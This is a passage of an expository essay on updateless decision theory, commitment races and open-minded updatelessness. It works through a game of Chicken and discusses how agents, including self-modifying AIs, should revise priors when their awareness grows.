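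Finally, designers could install the disposition directly. Soares and Fallenstein think designers have to attend to this, because a causal system would not correct the weakness by improving itself. Yudkowsky was less worried about a first AI with limited abilities and a limited task. He thought a causal agent might be good enough if it considered only a narrow range of things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent across all domains, and couldn't freely rewrite itself. He still wanted its designers to understand logical decision theory, so that they would know which limits to impose.

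Installing the disposition in Alice moves the decision from her to her designers. If they reason causally, and a driver has already forecast what they will build, they will count the same 9d and leave her able to yield. They will make her unyielding only if they already judge by something other than causal consequences. Once installed, the disposition should last, because an agent that judges its policies from the standpoint of 5 pm will not find a better policy by switching to the standpoint of 7 pm.

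## Open-minded updatelessness and the game of Chicken, 2019 to 2023

Alice's 5 pm plan accounted for crazy drivers, who dare no matter what she does, but only because she had already thought of them. If her designers bind her to a plan before anyone has thought of such drivers, she will stick to it even though it ignores them. She could guard against this by thinking longer before she commits, but other agents can make her worse off for waiting.

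### Why agents commit while they are ignorant

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the pressure to commit first in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It arises among agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. If the stakes are low, concern for reputation restrains both tendencies, as when a child refuses to give a bully his lunch money because doing so would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo worries about encounters where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for this to work.

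"First" here means early in an agent's own thinking, not early by the clock. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. It therefore gains by committing before it has learned much about its rivals. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents in such a race want to do it before they have thought much about game theory or about one another. Demski saw the same pressure in the race between AIs whose early reasoners choose their policies.

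In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of bullying. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

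The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are two standard formulas for a fair division, and they can give very different results. Suppose two AIs have 100 units to share, get nothing if they fail to agree, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI insists on the formula that favors it, their demands add up to about 117.

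Kokotajlo argues that even a capable AI that foresees this problem may not commit to something more sensible. Such agents have a motive to learn more first, but he thinks their motive to influence others by committing early will lead them to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He held this view tentatively, though he later added that it had stood the test of time. He also recalled that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had no way to truly commit.

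Starting from these races, Macé and colleagues asked in 2023 what a committed agent should do when it conceives of a possibility that would have changed its commitment. For example, an AI that settled on the Nash solution may never have imagined that another could think a different division fair. The crazy driver, who dares regardless of what Alice does, is a simple stand-in for such cases. He could be rational and have committed to daring because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never thought of.

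### Why ordinary updating does not cover new ideas

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson call an agent aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. Unawareness is very common on this definition. Early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect, and someone choosing a career may forget to think about her health.

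The standard rule for learning a fact is conditionalization. After learning A, an agent's credence in any proposition B should be her earlier credence in A and B together, divided by her earlier credence in A. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, uses the example of someone wondering about her friend Jan's politics. Suppose she gives a credence of 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. If she learns that Jan is not a conservative, the rule raises the other two credences to 1/2. But if she acquires the concept of a leftist, she has learned no fact about Jan, so the rule does not apply. It can only redistribute credence among possibilities she already had, and her credences in those already add up to 1.

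Having no credence in a possibility also differs from giving it a credence of zero. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points out that someone who gives an event zero probability is certain it won't happen and would bet all her wealth against it. Someone who has never conceived of the event has no opinion on whether it will happen.

Alice is in this position if she has considered only normal drivers, who predict her perfectly and respond in their own best interest. She is certain that such a driver will swerve if her policy is always to dare. If he dares anyway, she has seen something to which she gave probability zero, and she can't conditionalize on it without dividing by zero.

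Updateless agents usually handle new information with a policy that already covers it. Dai's AI, for example, could state in advance what it would say after every sequence of balls from the urn. Agents can't do this for new ideas because, as Pettigrew notes, anyone who considers a particular way her awareness might grow has already become aware in that way. Alice cannot include "swerve if I ever think of crazy drivers" in her policy without thinking of them.

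She could, however, give some credence to a catch-all possibility, such as "the driver is of some kind I haven't thought of", which might make her more cautious about committing. Many philosophers believe that the orthodox theory can't handle awareness growth because it would need catch-alls, which they regard as defective. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that this reasoning fails and that the orthodox theory suits awareness growth particularly well. But a catch-all doesn't settle what Alice should do when the crazy driver does occur to her. If she had given the catch-all 20%, she would still have to decide how much of that to assign to him.

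### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

A closed-minded agent, in the sense of Macé and colleagues, sticks to its plan even if its prior left out something important. If the agent discovers a rule that makes a planned action impossible, closed-mindedness doesn't specify what to do next. The agent could act open-mindedly in that one case, or follow the possible policy most similar to the one it intended.

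Open-minded updatelessness relies on open-minded priors. An agent has open-minded priors if, whenever it becomes aware of something new, it revises its priors to those it now thinks it should have assigned at time 0 over everything it is aware of.

The main proposal is called ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU), where "ex ante" means "judged from the outset". An agent is EA-OMU up to a given point in its history if, every time its awareness has grown so far, it does two things:

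1. It has open-minded priors.
2. It begins to follow the best of the available policies, judged from its hypothetical state of knowledge at time 0.

A policy is available if it prescribes the actions the agent has taken so far. Suppose Alice could have stayed at home for a payoff of −0.3. While she thought only of normal drivers, she preferred to race, because she expected to get 0 by always daring. If she later decides that half of all drivers are crazy, staying at home would have been the best policy, since she now expects −5 from always daring and −1 from yielding. But she is already on the road, so she picks the better of the two policies that involve racing, which is to yield. The restriction applies only to her own past actions, so she doesn't have to treat the other driver's move as settled, even if she has seen it.

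The state of knowledge at time 0 is hypothetical because it combines the evidence Alice had then with the possibilities she can conceive of now. The definition covers only her history so far, so an agent that has always been EA-OMU might still choose to become closed-minded later.

Macé and colleagues define time 0 as the perspective from which the agent decides to become updateless, which in their example is the start of the game. Their account works with either an evidential or a logical decision theory. If Alice uses causal decision theory and decides to become updateless at 7 pm, she still can't treat a forecast made at 6 pm as depending on her policy, and thinking of new kinds of driver won't change this. Open-mindedness alone therefore doesn't remove this limitation of Son of CDT.

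### Alice meets a driver she had not imagined

In the example that Macé and colleagues work through, Alice has thought only of normal drivers and has become updateless on that basis. Her policy is always to dare, and she is certain that the driver will foresee this and swerve. He dares, and she then thinks of the crazy driver for the first time. (Seeing him dare might have suggested other ideas instead, such as that her senses were deceiving her.)

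In ordinary models of choice, an agent's history is what she has seen and done. Here it also includes what she can conceive of, so Alice has three possible histories, and her policy needs a move for each. Her policy depends on p(C), the probability she now thinks she should have given to crazy drivers at time 0.

| History | The driver's move | Kinds of driver Alice conceives of | Her move if p(C) is above 1/10 | Her move if p(C) is below 1/10 |
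|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Swerves | Normal only | Dares | Dares |
| h₂ | Dares | Normal only | Dares | Dares |
| h₃ | Dares | Normal and crazy | Swerves | Dares |

Before seeing a dare, Alice pictures it as h₂, and she plans to dare in response because she expects that plan to prevent the dare. She never reaches h₂, because in the model seeing a dare makes her think of crazy drivers. When the driver does dare, she is at h₃ instead, which she could not have described in advance.

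There she uses the probability she should have had at time 0 to compare always daring, worth −10p(C) as before, with yielding, worth −1. She swerves if p(C) is 1/2, but dares and crashes if it is 1/20.

The dare prompts an open-minded Alice to think of crazy drivers, but she doesn't count it as evidence of how common they are. She asks what probability she should have given them before the race, had the idea occurred to her then, so she can still answer 1/20 with the crazy driver in front of her. An Alice who counted the dare as evidence would swerve, however rare she had thought crazy drivers were. This separates awareness growth from updating in theory, but it could be difficult to do in practice, since an idea prompted by a startling event tends to seem likely.

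A closed-minded Alice dares at h₃ whatever p(C) is. If half of all drivers are crazy, she averages −5, while the open-minded Alice averages −1. If p(C) is below 1/10, the two Alices act identically. The open-minded Alice always does what an updateless Alice would have done if she had thought of both kinds of driver from the start.

The model assumes that the normal driver is aware of everything throughout, and he forecasts her move at all three histories. If he predicts that she would swerve at h₃, he dares, knowing that this will make her aware that crazy drivers are possible. If he predicts that she would dare there, he swerves, and the possibility never occurs to her. He can therefore exploit her open-mindedness. Macé and colleagues define a variant that prevents this but prefer the version described here.

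In the model, any driver who dares against an unyielding Alice counts as crazy, even if the driver does so by mistake. A driver whose forecasts are 99% accurate therefore counts as crazy about 1% of the time, so p(C) should be at least that high, even if the population is sane.

### Which prior should she have had?

Alice's decision depends on whether p(C) is above or below 1/10. Macé and colleagues' model takes the rule for setting p(C) as an input. As a deliberately unrealistic example, they consider the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. With two kinds of driver, each gets 1/2, so Alice swerves.

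The result depends on how she sorts the drivers. If she thinks of k kinds of normal driver, perhaps distinguished by how they forecast, the principle assigns the crazy kind a probability of 1/(k + 1). With ten kinds of normal driver, p(C) falls to 1/11 and she dares, even though she has learned nothing about how common crazy drivers are.

The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, a term the economists Karni and Vierø introduced in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). It requires an agent to keep the ratios between her old probabilities when she adds a new possibility. If she thought cold rain tomorrow was four times as likely as cold snow, she should still think so after realizing it might be misty instead.

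This rule doesn't help Alice if she had thought only of normal drivers, because there is no ratio to keep. Suppose she had also thought of timid drivers, who always swerve, and considered normal drivers twice as likely as timid ones. Once she adds the crazy driver with probability p(C), always daring is still worth −10p(C). Yielding is worth −1 against normal and crazy drivers and 0 against timid ones, for an expected value of −(2/3 + p(C)/3). She should then swerve if p(C) is above 2/29, or about 7%. The old ratio helps determine this threshold, but she still has to judge whether p(C) exceeds it.

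It also isn't clear that she should keep the ratio, because a new idea can change how likely old ones are relative to each other, just as evidence can. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not merely good friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, so the old ratio should change.

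Steele and Stefánsson reject a possible defence that splits this case into two steps, in which a new possibility arrives without changing the old ratio and further learning then changes it. They reply that the further learning would be odd because nothing would prompt it. They also reject, as a general requirement, a weaker rule that would keep old probabilities fixed only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. For Alice, this rule would preserve her beliefs about what normal drivers do, but it would not settle p(C).

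One could apply reverse Bayesianism only to old possibilities whose comparison the new idea doesn't affect. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, tests such a restriction on two cases with the same formal structure. In one, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant he knows of. Then it occurs to him that there might be another tenant. The natural response is to lower his credence in each to perhaps 45% and give the remaining 10% to the other tenant. The restricted rule allows this.

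In Mahtani's other case, someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives even odds to heads and to the lion. She then realizes that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The restricted rule has her keep heads and the lion equally likely, so if she gives 10% to Stonehenge, heads falls to 45%. But the coin is still fair, so she should take the 10% entirely from the lion. Since the rule treats the two cases alike, Mahtani concludes that no good refinement of reverse Bayesianism will avoid the problem. The cases differ in background knowledge about coins and flats, which doesn't appear in the old probabilities.

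Reverse Bayesianism still has defenders, including Schipper, who expects it to become more useful in economics but shows that even a slight doubt about one's prior can undermine it. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in one prior and 10% in another, and acts on whichever she trusts most. When her awareness grows, she may find ten equally good ways to extend the favored prior to cover the new possibility, but only one way to extend the other. Each extension of the favored prior then gets 9%, while the other prior's extension keeps 10%, so she switches to that one. She follows reverse Bayesianism at every step, but to an outsider she seems to have abandoned it.

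Pettigrew approaches the question through six established arguments for conditionalization, asking what each implies when extended to awareness growth. All six support the same rule for evidence, but they diverge for new ideas:

- Two of them compare plans for changing one's credences by how well each plan is expected to turn out. They place no constraint on the agent, because she has no credences about how her awareness will grow and so can't calculate the expectation.
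- Two others require her present credences to be a weighted average of those she might later adopt. If her awareness could grow in more than one way, almost any actual change is compatible with this, since she can suppose that she would have changed in the opposite direction in another case.
- The remaining two ask which new credences look best by her old ones. If the new idea only subdivides an old possibility, they tell her to keep her old credences. If it adds a possibility outside the old ones, as the crazy driver does for Alice, they too place no constraint on her.

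Even where the last two arguments apply, Pettigrew thinks an agent can reasonably disregard them. Suppose Jan's friend discovers that there are two kinds of liberal, and changes her credences from 1/3 for each of three positions to 1/4 for each of four. She might explain that she would have started with 1/4 for each if she had known about all four. On Pettigrew's view, an agent's prior has authority over her only while she still sees the world through it, and a new idea can make her stop doing so. She may then adopt new credences, perhaps by setting her ur-prior afresh over the enlarged set of possibilities. The disruption is usually local, so the friend would not reconsider what she thinks about the number of white rhinos.

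Pettigrew's proposal closely resembles open-minded priors but supports them only in part. He permits the agent to rebuild her prior but does not require her to. He also has her update the rebuilt prior on all her evidence, whereas an updateless agent uses it to choose her policy without updating it. If Alice followed Pettigrew's full procedure, she would take the dare into account.

Macé and colleagues favor giving the agent general principles for assigning priors to any set of possibilities, which she reapplies whenever the set grows. Such principles might favor simple or natural hypotheses, though the calculations would often be intractable. For drivers, Alice might consider what kinds of evolutionary process shape the people she meets, and how often such processes produce someone who likes to crash. This would be better than counting categories because it uses what she knew at time 0 about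 how drivers come to be as they are.

Alice's principles may also change as she reflects. If she first relies on the principle of indifference and later prefers the evolutionary approach, p(C) might fall from 1/2 to 3%. She would then switch from swerving to daring without having met a new driver or thought of a new kind of driver. Macé and colleagues would like to extend their account to such changes, but they are not sure there are any principles an agent would endorse on reflection.

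If all rational agents share one ur-prior, as Meacham's objective Bayesians hold, then "the prior she should have had" refers to a single prior, even if Alice struggles to find it. If they don't, two equally reasonable Alices might settle on priors of 3% and 20%. One would then dare and crash while the other swerved, and both would be EA-OMU.

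## What open-mindedness does about commitments already made

An agent that changes its plan whenever it thinks of something new gives other agents a reason to influence what it thinks of. A normal driver can influence Alice's thinking this way by daring, if he foresees that she will swerve at h₃, the history in which a dare makes her think of crazy drivers.

### Daring in order to give Alice an idea

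Macé and colleagues call an agent awareness growth-exploitable if, for some priors and some type of adversary, its way of choosing policies lets two conditions hold. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policy the agent then considers best has a lower expected payoff against that adversary than the one it considered best before, when the agent judges both with its new awareness. Alice meets both conditions if she swerves at h₃, because yielding gets her −1 against a normal driver and always daring gets her 0.

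She accepts this loss because the same policy saves her more against crazy drivers. Suppose she gives each driver a 1/5 probability of being crazy and races on 100 evenings. If she always yields, she loses 1 point every evening, or 100 in total. If she always dares, she loses nothing to the 80 normal drivers but 10 points to each of the 20 crazy ones, or 200 in total. Compared with daring, yielding loses her 80 points against the normal drivers and saves her 180 against the crazy ones.

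If crazy drivers are more common than one in ten, she therefore has no policy that is both unexploitable and ex-ante optimal (best from the outset), because she has to dare at h₃ to be unexploitable and swerve there to be ex-ante optimal. If they are rarer, daring satisfies both. According to Macé and colleagues, the conflict arises when an adversary can reveal a fact that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favor, and changing its mind is the agent's best policy over all cases even though it hurts the agent in the cases where the adversary reveals the fact.

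### Giving up revisions that an adversary could use

A closed-minded Alice is unexploitable, but she crashes into every crazy driver. Macé and colleagues define a compromise called unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU). An EA-OMU agent takes the best available policy by its rebuilt prior. A UE-OMU agent does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it accepts only policies that it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

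The compromise helps when nobody gains from the agent's change of mind. Suppose Alice had resolved to race at full speed and then thinks of black ice for the first time. If she can slow down without giving way, no other driver benefits, so a UE-OMU Alice can slow down where a closed-minded Alice would not. But a UE-OMU Alice treats crazy drivers exactly as a closed-minded Alice does, and dares at h₃ even if she now thinks that half of all drivers are crazy.

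Macé and colleagues think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her new prior and rejects policies that are worse from the outset under that prior, she has to accept that some drivers will exploit her. She also can't dismiss the conflict as hypothetical, because any crazy driver she meets will dare, which brings her to h₃.

Their preference seems right as long as she can trust the prior. Being unexploitable only ensures that nobody profits by mistreating you. Kokotajlo, who described commitment races, wrote in a later discussion that nobody can exploit a rock, and that an agent that never gives in to threats may still suffer badly from opponents who harm it without benefiting. The other participant added that refusing to give in protects an agent only from opponents who adjust to its refusal. Some opponents may have committed without checking whether the agent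 would refuse, because they feared that checking would weaken their own position.

### Can a commitment be worth anything if the agent can revoke it?

When the proposal appeared, a commenter objected that, in the usual version of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment makes it less valuable. If Alice is nearly certain that she is committing first against a rational driver, she should commit to daring. Being able to back out can only hurt her, because he might commit in the meantime. The possibility of a crazy driver makes this a different game, in which her choice should depend on how common such drivers are and when they commit.

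The commenter also denied that she could prepare for discovering that her probabilities were wrong. If she expects evidence to raise her probability of meeting a crazy driver, she should raise it now. If she suspects that her model is incomplete, she can be a little more cautious, which amounts to holding slightly different probabilities.

One of the proposal's authors agreed that an open-minded Alice sometimes gives up value to exploiters, but denied that she gives up expected value in the sense that matters. When she commits, she recognizes that she hasn't thought of everything, and she defers to a version of herself who has thought of more.

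The two sides measure the loss with different priors. The prior Alice held when she committed includes no crazy drivers, so under it she loses nothing by making a commitment she can't revoke. Under the prior she adopts after thinking of them, with p(C) at 1/2, the commitment loses her 4 points a game compared with yielding. The commenter is right that she can only commit on the probabilities she has at the time. But it doesn't follow that she should keep using them once she thinks they are badly incomplete.

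The author agreed that Alice should allow for drivers she hasn't thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which is about agents who learn how causes and effects are connected, helps to show why this isn't enough. It considers an agent who knows she is missing some models but not what they are, so she can't give each of them a little probability. In the same position, Alice can suspect that her list of drivers is incomplete, but she can't work out what always daring would earn her against the ones she has left out.

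### Racing to influence what others think of

Kokotajlo raised a different worry, that the race to commit would continue as a race to make others aware of new strategies. Suppose everyone follows the policy that looks best by a reconstructed prior. A driver can adopt an extreme strategy that Alice has never considered and so get her to add it to her prior, perhaps with substantial probability. If her best policy by the new prior is to do what he wants, he has a reason to adopt the strategy before she commits any further. An EA-OMU agent that hasn't thought of a particular threat would then give in on first receiving it, even though it never counts the threat as evidence.

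An author replied that this leaves Alice no worse off than if she had been aware of everything from the start. If she had always known that half of all drivers were crazy, she would also yield, and normal drivers would also take advantage of her. Kokotajlo asked why this was less objectionable than ordinary exploitability, since someone who gives in to threats might also have wanted to give in if she had known from the start that they were coming. The author answered that Kokotajlo was describing certainty about a dare, whereas the argument requires only awareness that crazy drivers exist. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent's reconstructed prior is probably harder to influence than its beliefs after updating, because acts that the prior already allows for don't change it. Once Alice has thought of crazy drivers, she would learn nothing she would use from a second dare. He still thought this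 solved only part of the problem.

The author also claimed that awareness growth gives other agents a reason to tell Alice only things she would have wanted to be aware of at the outset. This seems too strong if they can choose which things to tell her. Under the principle of indifference, she dares if she distinguishes ten kinds of normal driver from the crazy kind, but swerves if she thinks of only one normal kind. A normal driver can therefore get her to swerve by making her aware of crazy drivers but not of the different kinds of normal driver. She would have wanted to know about crazy drivers, but only together with the other kinds. A better rule for setting priors would defeat this trick, but an adversary could still choose the order in which she thinks of things.

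Soto has doubted more generally that anyone can identify in advance which changes of mind are safe. In the discussion of Demski's *in defense of open minded udt* (2024), he asked why we should assume that nobody would punish an agent for revising its view of which beliefs it endorses, since others can react to those beliefs as they can to any other part of the world. Demski was willing to make that assumption to get clean results, provided the resulting theory behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed.

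DiGiovanni agrees that open-mindedness can prevent clashes between agents that commit to incompatible demands only because one of them didn't think of another reasonable way to divide things. Take the two AIs that share 100 units. The second has committed itself to the Nash solution, which gives it 50, and has never thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives it about 33, until it meets an AI that demands that division. Let k be the share of such AIs that would insist whatever it did, and suppose the rest demand 67 units only from an AI that they expect to accept. Insisting on 50 is worth 50(1 − k) to it and accepting is worth 33, so an open-minded AI accepts if k is above about 1/3. A closed-minded AI would insist on 50 even if k were 1.

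Other clashes occur because agents deliberately ignore what the other side has demanded, and open-mindedness doesn't prevent these. If two updateless drivers both refuse to let the other's choice influence their own, they in effect choose simultaneously. Suppose each gets −0.5 if both swerve, and the other payoffs are as before for both. Each then does better to dare if the chance of the other daring is below 1/19, or about 5%. If both start with an estimate of 3%, both dare and crash, although neither has overlooked anything. Sharing a decision theory doesn't help either, because they may start from different priors.

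### When would an open-minded agent close its mind?

Macé and colleagues suggest that an EA-OMU agent would want to commit itself to a known policy from then on only if at least one of three things were true:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation than following a fixed policy.
- The agent believes that staying open-minded could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse.
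- Others respond differently to open-minded and closed-minded agents, even when everything else is equal. For example, a fixed policy might be easier to simulate and so make a more effective commitment.

The last of these could matter even if Alice intends to dare in any case. Suppose drivers forecast her correctly 99% of the time if she is closed-minded, but only 95% of the time if she is open-minded, because they also have to guess what she will think of. If all the drivers are normal, always daring is worth −0.10 to her when she is closed-minded and −0.50 when she is open-minded. She then has to weigh the 0.4 she would gain by becoming closed-minded against what she would lose in situations that her plan doesn't cover, and she can't list those situations.

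Exploitation is another case of others responding differently, and it again gives an agent reason to commit early. Consider an Alice who has never thought of crazy drivers but knows that drivers can sometimes change her mind by giving her new ideas. Under her current prior, she gets 0 if she is closed-minded, because every driver swerves, but might get −1 if she is open-minded. Closing her mind therefore looks better to her when she knows least, and if half of all drivers turn out to be crazy, doing so will get her −5 on average. Macé and colleagues note that a rigorous treatment would have to model what an agent believes about its own later, more aware beliefs, which their framework doesn't do. It remains unsettled whether an agent that sees the advantages of open-mindedness would stay open-minded.

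### A dare that came before the rewriting

The following analysis is original. It applies open-mindedness to the driver who moves at 6 pm, an hour before Alice can rewrite herself. He forecasts perfectly, and she reasons causally when she rewrites herself.

She can put time 0 at 7 pm, when she rewrites herself, or move it back to 5 pm. She may already have thought of drivers who forecast her behavior before the rewriting, or she may first think of them when she sees a dare at 8 pm. If she first thinks of them at 8 pm, her earlier plan depends on which drivers she had in mind instead. If she had thought only of drivers who examine her after 7 pm, she expected her rewriting to deter them and made herself unyielding. If she had thought only of drivers who act out of habit and forecast nothing, she expected it to deter nobody and left herself able to yield.

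The table gives her payoff against the 6 pm driver if she can tell when he made his forecast, he foresees the kind of agent she will become, and she thinks drivers like him are more than nine times as common as drivers who dare out of habit.

| How Alice rewrites herself at 7 pm | She had thought of 6 pm forecasts | She had thought only of drivers who examine her after 7 pm | She had thought only of drivers who act out of habit |
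|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 at 7 pm, closed-minded | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Time 0 at 7 pm, open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Time 0 at 5 pm, closed-minded | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Time 0 at 5 pm, open-minded | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice is open-minded, the result depends only on where she puts time 0, not on what she had thought of by 7 pm. The dare leads her to add the 6 pm driver to her prior. But if she judges from 7 pm, he has already moved, and she yields to him just as she would have if she had always known about him. This supports reading open-mindedness as changing the possibilities in the prior but not the vantage point.

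Judging from an earlier time isn't enough on its own either, as the last column shows. If Alice judges from 5 pm but considers only habitual drivers, she yields, because she sees no point in resisting people who aren't responding to her. She dares only after she also considers drivers who forecast at 6 pm and asks what she should have planned at 5 pm with them in mind. She therefore needs both proposals to handle a kind of early forecast that she has never imagined.

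She also needs the driver to predict, at 6 pm, that she will choose as if from an earlier vantage point, that his dare will make her think of drivers like him, and which prior she will then decide she should have had. If he gets any of this wrong, he may dare, and she will crash. DiGiovanni has noted that other agents may not believe that an agent is updateless, because nearly all ordinary decisions reward updating. They have even more reason to doubt it when the policy depends on an idea that the agent hasn't had yet.

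### Losing by learning about early forecasts

The second row of the table shows how open-mindedness can hurt an agent. A closed-minded Alice who had thought only of drivers who examine her after 7 pm binds herself to dare against everyone. She doesn't know that at 6 pm one driver had already forecast what she would do, so she makes no exception for him. He foresees this and swerves, so her ignorance happens to protect her. An open-minded Alice who started out equally ignorant learns about him from his dare, sees that her rewriting couldn't have affected it, and swerves. He foresees this and dares.

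Whether he has exploited her, in Macé and colleagues' sense, depends on the vantage point. Judged from 5 pm, he has, because she gets −1 and her earlier policy would have got her 0. A causal Alice who judges from 7 pm takes his dare as given, so she compares the −1 with the −10 her earlier policy would have earned against him. From there, the new idea has left her 9 better off, so the second condition for exploitability fails.

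The commenter who objected to revocable commitments said that a "crazy" driver is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. If Alice judges from 7 pm, she has to agree. But if she judges from 5 pm, the remark is false, because a driver who forecasts at 6 pm would have swerved if Alice's policy had been different.

### Could a better prior move the vantage point?

One might hope that open-mindedness can still provide the earlier vantage point, through the prior that the agent "should have had". In the discussion of *in defense of open minded udt*, one of the proposal's authors wrote that the original idea was to let an agent revise its prior after philosophical reflection as well as awareness growth, perhaps arriving at an objective prior. Another reply from the authors' side linked the proposal to the version of Meacham's theory in which agents judge by an ur-prior, and suggested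 that the ur-prior changes as awareness grows.

An ur-prior contains no evidence, so switching to one would discard what an agent has learned as well as change its list of possibilities. Suppose Alice uses evidential decision theory and has already seen the driver dare when she decides to become updateless. If she judges from what she knew at that moment, she yields. If she judges from an ur-prior, her vantage point moves back to before she saw his move, and she is again uncertain what he will do. She treats being unyielding as evidence that he swerves, so she dares if she thinks crazy drivers are rare enough.

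Open-mindedness doesn't help a causal Alice who is deciding whether to rewrite herself at 7 pm. Becoming unyielding lowers her expected payoff by 9d, where d is her credence that the driver has already dared. A different prior can change d, but it doesn't remove the loss. If she forgot everything she knew about him and set d to 1/2, she would still expect to lose 4.5. She would see a benefit only if she evaluated the policy as though she were choosing it at 5 pm, when it could still affect his forecast.

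### What a causal Alice would install

Alice has good reason to make her successor open-minded about drivers who will examine it after 7 pm. Its open-mindedness will affect how they behave, so she can count the gains and losses as ordinary consequences of the rewriting. By the successor's later prior, open-mindedness never loses on average, and it gains 10p(C) − 1 per game when p(C) is above 1/10. Alice therefore has to decide whether she trusts that prior more than her own at 7 pm, and judge how easily other drivers could manipulate it.

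She would also want her successor to be open-minded about forecasts made before the rewriting, and this helps the people who made them. Suppose a driver has based his forecast on something she hasn't thought of, such as an old medical record. If he dared, a closed-minded successor that never yields would crash into him, while an open-minded one would recognize that nothing it does can affect his choice, and swerve. At 7 pm she counts this as a gain of 9d. Her successor would then yield to every kind of early mover it can come to imagine, including kinds she could not have written into its rules.

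She won't accept time 0 at 5 pm, because she loses 9d by doing so whether or not her successor is open-minded. The agent she builds is an open-minded Son of CDT. It handles opponents she failed to foresee better than the closed-minded kind does, but a driver who moved early and forecast her well has more reason to count on it.

Evidential agents may put similar limits on their successors. In the discussion of Demski's essay, a commenter argued that an updateless evidential agent would not want its later self to use the same theory unchanged. The later self's decisions may correlate with facts that the earlier self's decisions do not, and the earlier self would think it bad for those correlations to influence the later self's decisions. Demski answered that one could assume that deciding to act later and binding oneself now to that act have the same correlations, because others should care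 only about the policy, not how the agent arrived at it. The commenter agreed that this assumption would probably defeat the argument but doubted that it usually holds. For example, a person programming an early AI probably makes decisions that correlate mostly with those of other people and evolved creatures, whereas the decisions of a superintelligence a thousand years later would correlate mostly with those of other superintelligences.

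An open-minded successor faces the same question whenever it thinks of a new kind of driver. Suppose that at 8 pm it thinks of a driver who can forecast minds like its own but could never have forecast Alice's mind at 7 pm. Under Demski's assumption, the successor can treat the driver's move as depending on its policy. Without that assumption, Alice at 7 pm, if she reasons evidentially, sees no connection between her choice and the driver's move, and she would want her successor to yield.

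## Which prior, and can an agent bound to it learn? The argument since 2024

An updateless Alice dares at 8 pm if crazy drivers are rare under her prior and yields if they are common, and nothing she sees on the road changes that prior. Since 2024, people who work on updateless choice have argued about whether an agent can safely bind itself to such a prior, and which prior it should use.

### Which facts should an agent use?

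In 2024, Martín Soto disputed a claim he had heard in discussions, that conflicts between superintelligent agents won't be a problem because such agents will be updateless. He pointed out that "updateless" covers many kinds of agent, from those that fix all their future conduct by their present prior to those that update on almost everything. Most possible agents update on some kinds of information and ignore others, and they don't fall on a single scale. For example, an agent that ignores coin tosses but uses digits of pi is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse.

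For every fact, an agent has to weigh using it to fit its actions to its situation against ignoring it to preserve its influence over others who respond to its policy. Soto argues that an agent can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, since others can exploit a choice that depends on the facts, and a choice that doesn't depend on them is determined by the prior.

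Yudkowsky answered that an agent that fears information didn't look updateless to him. An updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. The only exception is a perverse opponent who punishes it merely for having learned something, even though doing so also hurts the opponent. The example of Alice's radio station supports Yudkowsky, since her 5 pm plan can use the reports she hears and disregard the dares she sees.

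Soto agreed, and said he had described agents as "scared" of information partly to make the point simple. He worries that an agent has only its prior to decide which facts to use, and different priors give different answers. Suppose 5% of all drivers are crazy, and that on one evening in ten the station correctly reports that 30% of that evening's drivers are. Always daring gets Alice −0.5 on average. Yielding after a report gets her −0.3 if the station is honest. But if normal drivers can pay for false reports, they will do so whenever they race her, and yielding after a report gets her about −1.18. She should use the reports only if she thinks the chance that drivers can buy false ones is below 23%. An Alice who starts at 15% uses them, and one who starts at 30% doesn't. Neither can resolve this by investigating unless she first decides to let her policy depend on what she finds.

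Soto argued that an agent that fixes its prior after thinking about commitment races for three seconds may be stuck with a terrible policy, because it has decided not to use the facts that would correct it. Agents with different priors may also make commitments that clash. He had seen no convincing argument that superintelligences would converge on beliefs, or on ideas of fairness, that let them avoid this. He didn't expect greater intelligence to be enough, because it makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not a copy of oneself, and bargaining with equally capable agents is more like playing the copy. He put the chance that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness below 50%.

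Soto also doubted that competition would favor highly updateless agents. An agent that always dares bets heavily on its prior being right, and gamblers who stake everything on favorable odds tend to go broke before cautious ones do. But an updating agent may lose its resources to those who exploit it, and he did not claim to know which effect is larger.

### The same coin every week

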